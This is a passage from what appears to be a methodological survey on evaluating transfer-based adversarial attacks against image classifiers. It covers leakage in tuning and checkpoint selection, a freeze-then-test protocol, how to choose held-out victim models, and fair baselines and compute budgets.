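$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[C(x_i^{t_i^*}) \neq y_i\big]$$

To decide when to stop on one image, the researcher finds the step at which the victim misclassifies most of the other 999 images and stops there.

The rule leaves out one image but still uses the victim, and leaving out one image in a thousand makes almost no difference. If the victim misclassifies at least two more images at one step than at any other, that step still has the most misclassifications whichever image is removed. Every image then gets the same step, and the reported rate is the peak of the victim's own curve. With a smaller margin, the reported rate can be slightly below the peak. Since $C$ is the victim's own output, the stopping point can also differ between victims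 in the table.

No transfer attacker could do this, because it takes the victim's answers on 999 labelled images at each of 100 steps, or about 100,000 queries. An attacker with that much access would do better to submit successive versions of the one image they want misclassified and stop when the victim gets it wrong.

The rule is more defensible for comparing attacks. Each attack is scored at its best step, so none loses because it was stopped too early or too late. But the results are best read as upper limits, and the rule favors attacks whose success peaks sharply and then collapses. If only the baseline collapses, the rule reduces the new attack's measured gain.

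The study's own attack doesn't depend on leave-one-out selection. The attack adds a penalty on interactions between regions of the perturbation, and Zhang and colleagues also tested it on three robust models without that selection rule. With a ResNet-34 surrogate, the penalty raised the success rate of PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM, from 9.8% to 26.5% on one model and by 8.6 and 12.1 percentage points on the other two.

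To make the rule usable, the attacker only has to take $C$ from pseudo-victims. On a set of tuning images, the attacker saves each image after every step, averages success over the pseudo-victims, and fixes one step number for all later images. This requires some extra predictions but no extra gradients.

### Which checkpoint to attack

Public model libraries usually offer only the finished model, so mainly attackers who train their own surrogate can choose a checkpoint. Doing so can strengthen the attack. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained surrogates on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, saved a copy after each one, and ran attacks on every second copy. The usual surrogate is the copy with the lowest validation loss, which they call fully trained. With a ResNet-18 surrogate and MI-FGSM, the fully trained copy reduced a GoogLeNet victim's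 accuracy to 26.6%, while the best earlier copy reduced it to 5.6%. For a DenseNet121 victim, the figures were 15.9% and 2.2%.

This comparison is between one fixed checkpoint and the best of about 45, chosen by their results on the victims themselves. That is technically a leak, but gaps of 14 and 21 points on 10,000 images are far too large to be luck. Miller and Vosoughi also found that, for each surrogate, the same epoch was best against every victim, except with an attack called TAP, which disturbs the surrogate's internal features. They conclude that an attacker could find the right epoch using other models, without querying the victim, and their evidence supports this for the five architectures they tested.

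Stopping training early doesn't always help, so the finding shouldn't become a fixed rule, such as always stopping a third of the way through. On ImageNet, an early copy of MobileNetV2 worked no better than the finished one, and it did slightly worse against DenseNet121. An attacker who compared the two copies on a pseudo-victim would notice this.

Gubri's group chose checkpoints without using the test models, as an attacker would have to. For each epoch, they crafted adversarial examples from 1,000 validation images and measured success on a separate set of validation models. On CIFAR-10 they picked epoch 54, which did almost as well as epoch 53, the best for the nine test models in hindsight. Epoch 54 also had a higher success rate than the fully trained surrogate on every test model, for example 44.3% compared with 26.3% on VGG19. On ImageNet they picked epoch 66, which improved success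 on nine of the ten test models but lowered it on the transformer Swin from 3.3% to 2.7%.

They also used the validation models to tune their own training method, RFN. RFN trains a surrogate whose loss stays low when its weights change slightly, and a setting ρ controls how large a change the training allows for. The table gives average success rates on CIFAR-10 for some of the values they tried.

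| ρ | Validation models (%) | Test models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 55.6 | 56.6 |
| 0.05 (usual value) | 78.1 | 79.7 |
| 0.3 | 81.7 | 85.4 |
| 0.4 (chosen) | 81.7 | 85.9 |
| 0.5 | 81.6 | 85.1 |
| 0.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

The chosen value is also the best one for the test models. Its gain over the usual value is larger on them than on the pseudo-victims, 6.2 points compared with 3.6, so gains from tuning on pseudo-victims don't always shrink on held-out models. But this was a fairly easy test because, although the two sets share no images or models, nearly every test model is closely related to one used for tuning. The validation set includes ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and VGG16, and the test set includes ResNet-18, DenseNet-201 and VGG19.

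### Which generator, and which surrogate

Some attackers train a neural network, called a generator, to turn any image into an adversarial one in a single pass. Earlier generators learned to disturb a whole layer of the surrogate, but in practice they mostly affected a few neurons that respond to similar patterns. Nakka and Alahi, in *NAT* (2025), instead train a separate generator against each of the 512 neurons in one layer of VGG16. They train all 512 generators briefly, on about 3% of the training images, rank them by how well they fool a chosen model, and finish training only the top 40.

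An attacker can rank the generators on the source model, VGG16, or on any second model. Nakka and Alahi tried VGG16, DenseNet121 and ResNet152, and used DenseNet121 for their main results. They call it a "held-out model", meaning only that it isn't the source. DenseNet121 and ResNet152 are among the 41 target models on which they report success, so the final average includes DenseNet121, the pseudo-victim.

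According to the published figures, removing DenseNet121 from the 41 targets would shrink the top-ranked generator's lead over LTP, the best earlier generator, from 16.0 points to 14.1 at worst. Across all 41 targets, the top-ranked generator fools the models on 60.6% of images on average, and LTP on 44.6%. Without DenseNet121, the first average falls to 59.9%. LTP's can't exceed 45.7%, which is what it would be if LTP never fooled DenseNet121.

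The choice of generator matters more than that one model. The table shows which generator ranks first under each selection method and its average success on all 41 targets.

| Generators ranked on | Neuron attacked by the winner | Average success on 41 targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (the source) | 329 | 56.4 |
| DenseNet121 | 250 | 60.6 |
| ResNet152 | 250 | 60.6 |
| The 41 targets, with hindsight | 391 | 64.4 |

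An attacker could not obtain the result in the last row, and a paper that gave 64.4% as the attack's success rate would be reporting a leaked result. Nakka and Alahi mention it only to show that a better ranking method could help. The VGG16 row shows what an attacker with a single model can expect. Nearly all 512 generators fool VGG16, so its scores barely distinguish the good ones from the rest. Of the 40 generators ranked highest using DenseNet121, 32 are also in the top 40 using ResNet152, but only 20 are using VGG16. For ranking generators, one model that was not used to train them is clearly more useful than VGG16, the source model.

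The same reasoning applies to choosing the surrogate, which can affect results even more. In TA-Bench, the same attack left victims with an average accuracy of 32.7% when ViT-B was the surrogate and 58.6% when Inception-v3 was. A researcher who tries several surrogates on the final victims and reports the best has used those victims to select the surrogate. Miller and Vosoughi did this when they singled out ResNet-18 because its attacks did best on average across all their targets. An attacker could instead test each candidate surrogate on other known models and keep the one whose attacks transfer best.

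In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) find that a transfer attack from a randomly picked surrogate can do far worse than an attack that queries the victim. Their method, FiT, uses a few queries to the victim to pick the surrogate. This is fine as long as the paper counts the queries, but the resulting success rate doesn't belong in the same table column as those of attacks that send none.

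### Freeze, then test

A researcher can make all of these choices in one procedure, before the final victims produce any result.

1. Fix the pools. List the candidate surrogates, the pseudo-victims and the held-out victims, with the exact version and image processing of each, and divide the images into a tuning set and a test set. It is fine to run clean test images through the held-out victims to find the clean-correct subset, because the answers affect which images count and not how the attack works. If enough models are available, set a few aside as a reserve.
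2. Set a search budget. Decide how many combinations of settings, checkpoints and surrogates to try, with how many random seeds, and give the baseline the same allowance. Choose the score in advance, for example average success over the pseudo-victims, along with a rule for ties.
3. Tune. Use only the tuning images and the pseudo-victims, and keep a log of every trial, including the failures.
4. Freeze and record. Write down the settings, the number of steps, the surrogate and its checkpoint, the code version, and the comparison that the paper will report as its main result. A dated public record is best, but even a timestamped file helps.
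5. Open the held-out set once. Run the frozen attack and the frozen baseline on every held-out victim, and report every victim, including any on which the new attack loses.

If the held-out results look wrong because of a measurement error, such as an image resized incorrectly for one victim, the researcher can fix the error, rerun the same frozen attack and baseline, and report both sets of figures. The researcher can also safely add a baseline that a reviewer requests, provided they tune it on the pseudo-victims with the same budget and don't change the main attack.

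If the results lead to any change in the attack, even a small one that seems obviously right, every held-out victim whose results the researcher has seen becomes a pseudo-victim for the new version. The researcher can go back to step 3 and test the new version on the reserve models. If there is no reserve, the paper should report how many times the attack was tested on the held-out set and what changed between tests, and call the later figures tuning results.

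When models are too scarce for a separate held-out set, they can take turns. Suppose a researcher has twelve models in four architecture families. The researcher sets one family aside, tunes on the other three, freezes the attack, and tests it on the family left out, then starts again from scratch with the next. If $S_m(\theta)$ is the success rate on model $m$ with choices θ (settings, step number, checkpoint and so on), the choices for the round that leaves out family $g$ are

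$$\theta_{-g} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{M_{-g}} \sum_{m \notin g} S_m(\theta)$$

where $M_{-g}$ is the number of models outside $g$ that serve as pseudo-victims in that round. The researcher measures $S_m$ on tuning images when choosing θ, and on test images when reporting results for the models in $g$. This is leave-one-out selection with models in place of images, and an attacker could carry out any single round. Leaving out whole families is safer than leaving out single models, since a ResNet-101 in the tuning pool tells the researcher a lot about a ResNet-50 outside it.

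For the rotation to work, each round must use the left-out family only for testing. That family can't supply the surrogate, and an attack such as BETAK can't use its gradients. The baseline needs the same four rounds of tuning. Each round may end with different settings, so the average describes the tuning procedure rather than any single version of the attack. Researchers who want to publish one version usually tune once more on all twelve models and cite the rotation's average as an estimate of how well that version will transfer.

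Rotation does not keep the test independent if the researcher redesigns the attack after seeing the results. A researcher who looks at all four rounds, thinks of a better loss function and runs them again has used every model to shape the attack, and needs at least one new model to test it.

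## Choosing the held-out victims

Freezing an attack before the final test helps only if the final victims differ from the models used for tuning. If a researcher tunes on Inception-v3, for example, the final victim might be an Inception-v3 that was trained on adversarial examples to resist them. This model has different weights and influenced no choice about the attack, so it counts as held out, but it shares the pseudo-victim's architecture and usually its training images. Success on it is evidence that the attack transfers to robust models, but very weak evidence that it transfers to unfamiliar architectures.

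*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) compared several properties of surrogates and found that two correlated strongly with attack success, much more so than the others. One is the surrogate's smoothness, or how gradually its gradients change as the input changes. The other, its similarity to the victim, is the one that matters when choosing victims. Architecture, training data, training method, robustness, size and input processing can all affect similarity, and a victim can be new in only one of these six respects.

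### Architecture and training method

Li and colleagues ran SGM, the attack that weakens some gradient paths by a fixed factor, from a convolutional surrogate and from a transformer. The table gives each victim's remaining percentage accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Both runs use a budget of 8/255 and the benchmark's stronger back-end.

| Victim | Type | From ResNet-50 | From ViT-B |
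|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Older convolutional | 2.7 | 28.3 |
| Inception-v3 | Older convolutional | 7.9 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Older convolutional | – | 30.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Newer convolutional | 28.5 | 33.7 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | Newer convolutional | 29.4 | 37.2 |
| BEiT-B | Transformer | 36.8 | 15.6 |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 47.6 | 28.8 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 47.7 | 23.3 |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 48.3 | – |
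| MLP-Mixer-B | Neither | 38.7 | 25.9 |

Attacks crafted on ResNet-50 leave the transformers with 37 to 48% accuracy, and attacks crafted on ViT-B leave the convolutional victims with 28 to 37%. Attacks lose much of their effectiveness when they transfer between the families in either direction, and they lose more when they start from ResNet-50.

A model's family is only a rough guide to how well attacks transfer to it, though. ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNetV2-M are convolutional, but the attack from ResNet-50 leaves them with about 29% accuracy, far above VGG-19 and Inception-v3. ConvNeXt borrows design principles from transformers, and both models were trained with newer methods. A paper whose held-out convolutional victims are all older designs has tested only the convolutional models that are easier to attack.

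Training method can matter even when the architecture stays fixed. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture but differ in training method. The attack from ViT-B leaves DeiT-B with 28.8%, almost exactly what it leaves VGG-19, a network from another family. BEiT-B does much worse, at 15.6%, but it also does worse than DeiT-B against the attack from ResNet-50, by a similar margin. BEiT-B may therefore just be an easier victim, rather than especially close to ViT-B.

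Models with different names can also be closely related. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) crafted examples on an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. On these examples, the larger EfficientNet-B7 had 14.4% accuracy and MobileNetV3-Large had only 5.4%. The researchers note that MobileNetV3 incorporates elements of EfficientNet's design.

The victim closest to the surrogate is the same architecture trained again from different random weights. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) used 102 VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights, with two as surrogates and the other 100 as victims. Testing on such victims can show whether an attack has overfitted to one set of weights, but not whether it transfers to other architectures.

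### Training data, size and input processing

Training data is the least explored of these differences, because under the usual threat model the attacker has the victim's training data. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) reports a common assumption that attacks transfer better when the two models' training data overlap more. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) trained models on images from Bing and from Google, and used each group to attack the other. The direction made almost no difference for telling cats from dogs, but for telling men from women, attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained victims worked better than the reverse. This shows that the data source can matter, but the data are mismatched in both directions, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the mismatch itself weakens the attack.

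A larger version of a known model is usually a close relative. In experiments by Awad and colleagues, an attack from an ordinary DenseNet121 cut DenseNet201's accuracy from 74.8% to 8.5%, but ViT-B/16's only from 83.8% to 53.1%. TA-Bench's 15 held-out victims include larger versions of models used for tuning (ViT-L, DeiT-L and BEiT-L) and large second-generation versions of ConvNeXt and Swin. At least these five belong in a group of near relatives, though they are legitimate victims.

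Size alone seems to offer little protection against transfer. *RobustBlack* compares adversarially trained networks ranging from a ResNet18 with 12 million parameters to a WideResNet50 with 69 million. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong white-box attacks, succeeds on 50.5% of images for the ResNet18 and 42.9% for the WideResNet50. MI-FGSM, transferred from an ordinary surrogate, succeeds on 1.3% for both, but a success rate that low would make an effect of size hard to see.

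Input processing can turn a familiar classifier into a difficult victim. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the 2026 benchmark) placed various purifiers, which try to remove adversarial changes from an image, in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. With a budget of 4/255, examples crafted through a simple averaging filter succeeded on every image when the victim used a Gaussian filter, but on only 7.4% when it used DiffPure, which rebuilds the image with a diffusion model. Crafting through another diffusion purifier raised success against DiffPure to 63.6%. The attacker had the classifier's gradients, so these victims are new only in their processing.

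Differences in how models process inputs can also accidentally spoil a comparison. Awad and colleagues found that some MobileNet software takes pixel values from −1 to 1, while other models take 0 to 255 and rescale internally. A budget of 1 on the first scale equals about 128 on the second. They added a rescaling layer to the models that lacked one, so that a given budget allowed the same change on every model.

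### Robust victims and robust surrogates

Three recent studies replaced ordinary surrogates with robust ones, and their results seem to conflict. The table gives the change in attack strength in percentage points, where a positive number means the robust surrogate worked better. The row for *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) uses the paper's ImageNet results and the middle-ranked of its three robust surrogates.

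| Study | Robust surrogates | Budget | Ordinary victims | Robust victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Mildly robust, trained at 2/255 | 16/255 | +6.3 | +34.9 |
| Fenaux and colleagues | Middle-ranked public defence | 4/255 | −25.1 | +2.5 |
| *RobustBlack* | Strongly robust | 4/255 | −35.2 | +6.4 |

In all three studies, robust surrogates help against robust victims. The studies' results for ordinary victims conflict, and their designs differ in both the strength of the adversarial training and the attack budget. The averages in *RobustBlack* also include some attacks that query the victim.

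Results from Li and colleagues suggest that the perturbation budget can change whether an ordinary or an adversarially trained surrogate transfers better. With their stronger back-end and a budget of 8/255, an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate left ordinary victims with 35.7% accuracy, compared with 43.0% for an adversarially trained one. At 16/255, the adversarially trained surrogate was more effective, leaving victims with 9.7% accuracy compared with 15.3% for the ordinary one. Claims about which surrogate transfers better therefore need to state the budget.

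In the first study, attacks from robust surrogates lowered average accuracy by almost the same amount for robust and ordinary victims. Robust victims fell 51.2 points, from 64.3% to 13.2%, and ordinary victims fell 51.7 points, from 78.3% to 26.6%. The robust victims ended with lower accuracy because they started lower, not because they were easier targets. They are also robust only to small changes, and a white-box attack at 5/255 leaves them with between 6 and 13% accuracy. Even at 16/255, though, attacks from ordinary surrogates lower their accuracy by only 16.2 points.

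Fenaux and colleagues also report no clear link between a surrogate's robustness and transfer, but this finding covers only defended surrogates, so it does not contradict their table. They ranked defended CIFAR-10 models by white-box robustness, took one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate, and used these ten to attack the other defended models. For all nine attacks, the correlation between surrogate robustness and attack success fell between −0.5 and 0.5. With ten surrogates, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link.

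A high rank on a robustness leaderboard doesn't guarantee resistance to transfer attacks. One victim in *RobustBlack*, which combines a robust model with an ordinary one, ranked second against AutoAttack. But several transfer attacks, including MI-FGSM, fooled it more often than they fooled plain adversarially trained models ranked far below it. The researchers suspect that the ordinary component is responsible, because the surrogates were also ordinary models.

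### Stricter protocols and their limits

Wang and colleagues argue that the common test, an untargeted attack at 16/255, can exaggerate transfer. They propose several controls, each meant to prevent a different misreading of a high success rate.

Their main control is to cut the budget to 4/255, because a large perturbation may damage the picture enough to confuse many models, even if those models share no particular weakness. With an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate, the average success of OPS, a 2025 attack that transforms the input in many ways, falls from 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at 4/255. But general damage can't fully explain the success at 16/255, because plain PGD at that budget averages only 6.2% on the same three victims. A more direct check would be to add one image's perturbation to a different image and count the errors that remain.

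The smaller budget makes attacks harder to tell apart. At 4/255, five of the seven tested attacks average between 5.5% and 8.6%. With 500 images, a rate of 7% on one victim has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so much of their ranking could be due to chance. Using 5,000 images would reduce the standard error to about 0.4 points.

Targeted attacks are another way to rule out general damage, since a damaged image is unlikely to produce one chosen label. At 16/255, OPS reaches the target on 11.7% of images, and no other attack exceeds 1.6%. However, the attacks ran for only ten steps, which may be far too few for a targeted attack, as Suya's group showed. AWT, one of the seven, reached the target on just 13.6% of images even on the surrogate, so its zero success rate on the victims may be due to an unfinished attack as much as to poor transfer. At 4/255, targeted success is close to zero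 for every attack, and Wang's group doesn't recommend that version as a main test.

Wang and colleagues paired an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one to separate the effect of architecture from that of robustness. At 4/255, the seven attacks succeeded on 0.4 to 2.2% of images when crafted on the ordinary model and tested on the robust one, and on 1.4 to 6.4% in the other direction. A shared architecture is therefore not enough for transfer, though it can still help. In another of their tests, at 16/255, PGD on a robust Swin-B fooled the ordinary Swin-B on 95.6% of images and three other ordinary models on 68 to 79%.

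The group also divides transfer success by white-box success on the same victim:

$$\mathrm{nTASR} = \frac{\text{success when transferred to the victim}}{\text{success when crafted on the victim itself}}$$

Dividing an attack's transfer rate by its success rate with full access to the victim is meant to stop a robust victim from making every attack look untransferable. If an attack with full access succeeds on only 30% of images, a transfer rate of 15% is quite good. But the denominator depends on the attack as well as the victim, so an attack that does poorly with full access can get a high ratio. Against the robust ResNet-50, PGD transfers on 0.4% of images and succeeds on 32.2% with full access, for a ratio of 0.012. Another attack, P2FA, transfers on 0.6% and succeeds on 2.0% with full access, for a ratio of 0.30. P2FA therefore looks about 24 times as transferable as PGD, although it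 transferred on three images out of 500 and PGD on two. Using the success rate of one strong white-box attack as the denominator for every method would remove this distortion, and papers should report the unnormalised rates either way.

### When the clean-correct subset changes

The last control is a clean-correct subset, which contains only the images that every model in the compared set $V$ classifies correctly:

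$$C(V) = \{\, i : f_m(x_i) = y_i \ \text{for every } m \in V \,\}, \qquad C(V \cup \{v\}) \subseteq C(V)$$

Adding a victim can only shrink the subset, which can change the scores of victims already in the table. Suppose an attack fools an existing victim on 400 of 1,000 images. A new victim misclassifies 100 of the clean images, so those images leave the subset. The attack had fooled the existing victim on 80 of them, so that victim's score drops from 40% to 320 out of 900, or 35.6%, although neither the attack nor that victim has changed.

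Including weak models removes the most images. The robust MobileNetV3-Large trained by Awad and colleagues classifies 57% of clean images correctly, so including it would remove about 43% of an unfiltered sample. The images that remain after many such cuts are easy for every model to classify, and they may be harder to attack than the images a deployed system receives.

Li and colleagues report accuracy, which avoids rebuilding the subset for each new victim, but the score then includes that victim's clean errors. In TA-Bench's results for three robust victims, the weakest attack leaves an average accuracy of 97.2%. Clean errors may account for some of the remaining 2.8%, but readers cannot tell without a clean accuracy for comparison. This matters because most of the attacks lower accuracy by only a few points more.

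A researcher who knows the full list of victims at the start, including any reserve models, can build the subset from all of them. For later additions, it is simplest to publish a file recording whether each victim classified the clean and attacked versions of each image correctly. Others can then compute a common subset for whichever models they want to compare. They can also score each victim on all the images it originally classified correctly, which keeps old scores stable but scores different victims on different images.

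### Near, far and robust groups

A good held-out list has three groups, and the paper should report each separately. The near group contains relatives of the surrogate or the pseudo-victims, such as retrained copies and larger versions. The far group contains models from architecture families not used in tuning, preferably with varied training data and input processing. The robust group contains adversarially trained models, including at least one whose ordinary version is also on the list, so that readers can see the effect of robustness within the same architecture. The paper should state the budget used to train each robust model.

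Whether a victim is "near" or "far" depends on which models the researcher used for tuning. Swin-B is far if they tuned only on convolutional networks, but near if they tuned on other versions of Swin. When the distance is unclear, comparing gradients can help. *RobustBlack* measured the cosine similarity between surrogate and victim gradients on 1,000 images, and found that robust victims' gradients were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. Researchers should take these measurements after freezing the attack, because using them to choose the surrogate would turn the victims into pseudo-victims.

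A single average hides large differences between types of victim. In the SGM table, the attack from ResNet-50 leaves the nine victims with 32.0% accuracy on average, but the two older convolutional networks average 5.3% and the four transformers 45.1%. A researcher could get almost any average between those last two figures by changing the mix of victims. Adding robust victims would distort the average further. With the same back-end but without SGM, a ResNet-50 surrogate leaves ordinary victims at 35.7% accuracy and robust ones at 94.2%.

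A method can also appear more useful on one group of models than on another. At 4/255, Wang and colleagues found that OPS beat PGD by 11.5 points when an ordinary ResNet-50 attacked ordinary models. When four robust models attacked one another, OPS and PGD averaged 5.9% and 5.8%.

Beside each group's mean, the paper should report the attack's lowest success rate on any victim, which is the attacker's worst case. For SGM, switching the surrogate from ResNet-50 to ViT-B lowers the victims' average accuracy by only 3.2 points, but lowers the highest accuracy of any victim from 48.3% to 37.2%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture would care about the second difference. Adding victims can make the worst case worse but never better, so it can be compared between attacks only when they are tested on the same victims.

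### How many victims are enough

The number of unrelated victims matters more than the total. If results for any two victims in a family have a correlation of ρ, then $n$ victims from that family carry about as much information about an average as

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, three relatives are worth 1.15 independent victims and ten are worth 1.22. After two or three members of a family, the researcher learns more from a model of a different kind.

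As a rule of thumb, a dozen victims is a reasonable target for most papers, with perhaps three near victims, five or six far victims from as many families as possible, and three or four robust victims trained by more than one method. In the 2026 benchmark, momentum's gains over I-FGSM had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points across victims. With that much variation, showing that a 2-point average gain extends to new victims would take about 30 unrelated models, probably more than the public libraries contain. A dozen victims can provide good evidence for a 10-point gain, but a paper should describe a 2-point gain as a result for those victims only.

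### Victims worn out by repeated use

A popular victim becomes less useful as a held-out test when researchers keep choosing methods that do well on it. Inception-v3 is the clearest case. Dong's group tested on models related to it when setting the momentum attack's decay factor, Liu's group used its gradients in BMAT, and it is still a victim in the 2026 benchmark. The other older Inception models, the standard ResNets, VGG-16, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 are in much the same position. This judgement is based on how often they appear in well-known papers; a proper ranking would require counting victims across the whole literature.

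Repeated use also makes newer models less suitable as held-out victims. ViT-B and Swin-B are becoming default choices, and there are few strong robust models. Li and colleagues, *RobustBlack*, and Wang and colleagues all include an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B from the same research group.

Overused victim models are still useful for comparison with older papers, and their results can go in a separate column. Those results shouldn't be used as evidence that an attack works on unfamiliar models. The best victims for testing that are models released after the researcher froze the attack, or models that colleagues trained privately and nobody has attacked before. A privately trained ResNet-50 is only partly unfamiliar, because its weights are new but the field has spent years designing attacks around its architecture. Closed commercial services can also provide unfamiliar victims, but they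 introduce other complications.

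## Comparing attacks on equal terms

Even with well-chosen victims, a comparison is unfair if the attacks use different surrogates. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the momentum attack MI-FGSM fools four vision transformers on 22.8% of images on average when the attacker crafts the examples on ResNet-50 alone. When the attacker uses ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks together, the average is 54.4%. The attack, budget, images and victims are the same in both runs. If a paper compared a new attack using four surrogates with an old one using a single surrogate, those 31.6 points could look like an improvement from the new method.

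Two success rates are comparable only if both attacks had the same perturbation budget, surrogate weights, number of white-box models, back-end and computing time, and a similar amount of tuning. The images given to the victims must also have been processed in the same way. Some differences in these conditions shift a success rate by a point or two, and others shift it by tens of points.

### The same models for every attack

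The Common Weakness Attack (CWA) is designed for attackers with several surrogates. In Wang and colleagues' tables, it uses the same four networks and averages a 39.7% success rate on the four transformers. That is 16.9 points better than MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone, but 14.7 points worse than MI-FGSM on a plain average of the four networks. Three other ensemble methods, SVRE, AdaEA and SMER, score within a point of plain averaging on these victims. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such methods outperform plain ensembles, which the figures don't support.

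Suya and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with attacks that query the victim. An attack called ODS-RGF uses four surrogates and needs 1,242 queries per image on average, while its published baseline, Square Attack, uses no surrogates and needs 2,317. Suya's group gave the baseline the same four surrogates in the most obvious way, by trying a transfer attack first and running Square Attack only on the images where the transfer attack failed. This needed 117 queries and succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

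### Baselines with the same augmentation

Many attacks compute several gradients per step on randomly altered copies of the image and average them. Any attack can do this, so a new method that includes it needs a baseline that includes it too. If $T_1, \dots, T_m$ are the random alterations, the baseline follows

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\big(f(T_j(x_t)),\, y\big)$$

with the same kind of alteration and the same $m$ as the new method.

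Li and colleagues built such baselines for three methods in TA-Bench. Variance tuning (VT) corrects each gradient using gradients at random nearby points, so its baseline adds random noise to the image. IR penalises interactions between regions of the perturbation and works with randomly dropped patches, so its baseline drops patches. TAIG averages gradients along a path of scaled images, so its baseline combines scaling with noise. All three baselines beat their matched methods, whether the limit was on each pixel value or on the perturbation's overall size. Li's group concludes that augmentation and averaging may account for most of these methods' gains.

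For variance tuning, the algebra makes this unsurprising. As Wang and colleagues write the method, the correction is

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla L(f(x'),y)\big] - \nabla L(f(x),y)$$

where $x'$ is a random point near $x$, and the attacker follows $\nabla L(f(x_t),y) + V(x_t)$. The gradient at $x_t$ cancels, which leaves the average gradient over noisy copies, and that is the baseline. The original method takes $V$ from the previous step, so there the cancellation is only approximate.

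Li's group ran the three methods with their published settings, so the methods might have done better with more tuning. But the result changes how to read earlier evidence for the interaction penalty. Zhang and colleagues measured its benefit on robust models against plain PGD, which does no averaging. That comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the averaging that comes with it.

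### The back-end can hide an attack or flatter it

Li and colleagues also tested attacks with two back-ends, plain I-FGSM and the stronger combination from their grid search. The table gives each attack's gain, meaning how many points lower the victims' average accuracy is than under the baseline. NAA suppresses the middle-layer neurons that contribute most to the surrogate's prediction. LinBP treats some of the surrogate's layers as linear when backpropagating gradients. SE treats successive blocks of a transformer as separate classifiers and attacks them together.

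| Attack | Surrogate | Gain on I-FGSM | Gain on the stronger back-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAA | Average of ten | 18.9 | −0.2 |
| SGM | ResNet-50 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| SGM | EfficientNetV2-M | 15.8 | 25.2 |
| LinBP | ConvNeXt-B | −0.7 | 14.8 |
| SE | DeiT-B | 1.1 | 18.0 |
| SE | ViT-B | 0.1 | −3.2 |

NAA is the best attack of its type on I-FGSM but adds nothing on the stronger back-end. There was still room for improvement, since the stronger baseline leaves the victims with 42.4% accuracy. Bad tuning doesn't explain the result either, because Li's group chose the layer to attack separately for each back-end. For ResNet-50, the best choice moved from layer 2 to layer 4, so keeping the old layer would have made the test unfair to NAA. The most likely explanation is that NAA and the stronger back-end fix the same weakness in I-FGSM.

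The momentum results of Wang and colleagues fit the pattern that NAA helps less on stronger back-ends. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they find that NAA gains about 6 points on MI-FGSM, which is stronger than I-FGSM but much weaker than the combination. For ResNet-50, Li reports that NAA gains 17.5 points on I-FGSM and loses 2.3 on the combination. The two studies use different victims and budgets, so only the order of the three results is very informative.

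A weak back-end can also make a good attack look worthless. With the weak back-end, LinBP does slightly worse than plain I-FGSM on ConvNeXt-B, and a researcher who tested only that combination would probably have dropped it. With the stronger back-end, it is one of the best attacks in the benchmark. It is therefore worth reporting results for both a simple back-end and a strong one, each with its own baseline.

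### "ResNet-50" is not one model

The surrogates in the last two rows of the table differ only in weights, but SE gains 18 points with DeiT-B and loses 3 with ViT-B. Two papers that both test SE on "a base-size vision transformer" could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

Torchvision, a widely used model library, now offers newer weights for the ResNet family, including ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues report that these weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, and they recommend using them for all evaluations through the library's "DEFAULT" option. This is good advice for victims, since a company building a classifier today would probably start from the newer weights, but it is weaker for surrogates, because an attacker can use whichever weights transfer best, including old ones. The library's maintainers can also point "DEFAULT" at different weights later,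 so a paper should name the exact version. Researchers who switch to newer weights also have to rerun their baselines instead of copying results from older tables.

### Budgets change gains as well as success rates

An attack's gain over a baseline can change with the budget, so a gain measured under one budget can't be quoted as the gain under another. In TA-Bench, ILA++, a successor to the intermediate-layer attack of Huang and colleagues, beats the stronger baseline by 0.9 points on average at 8/255 and by 4.2 points at 16/255. DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate before the attack, is 15.4 points worse than the baseline at 8/255 and 0.6 points better at 16/255.

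The kind of perturbation limit can also affect whether a method beats the baseline. Li's group could run SE on four surrogates. With I-FGSM, SE helped slightly on all four when they limited the change to each pixel value, but it did worse than the baseline on all four when they limited the perturbation's overall size instead.

### Steps, gradients and seconds

Most papers compare attacks after the same number of steps. But a step of one attack can cost many times more than a step of another. A rough count of the gradients needed for each image is

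$$G = T \times m \times N$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $m$ the number of altered copies per step and $N$ the number of surrogates. Ten steps of MI-FGSM on one surrogate need 10 gradients. Ten steps on an ensemble of four need 40. By Li and colleagues' account, variance tuning computes 20 gradients per step, which makes about 200.

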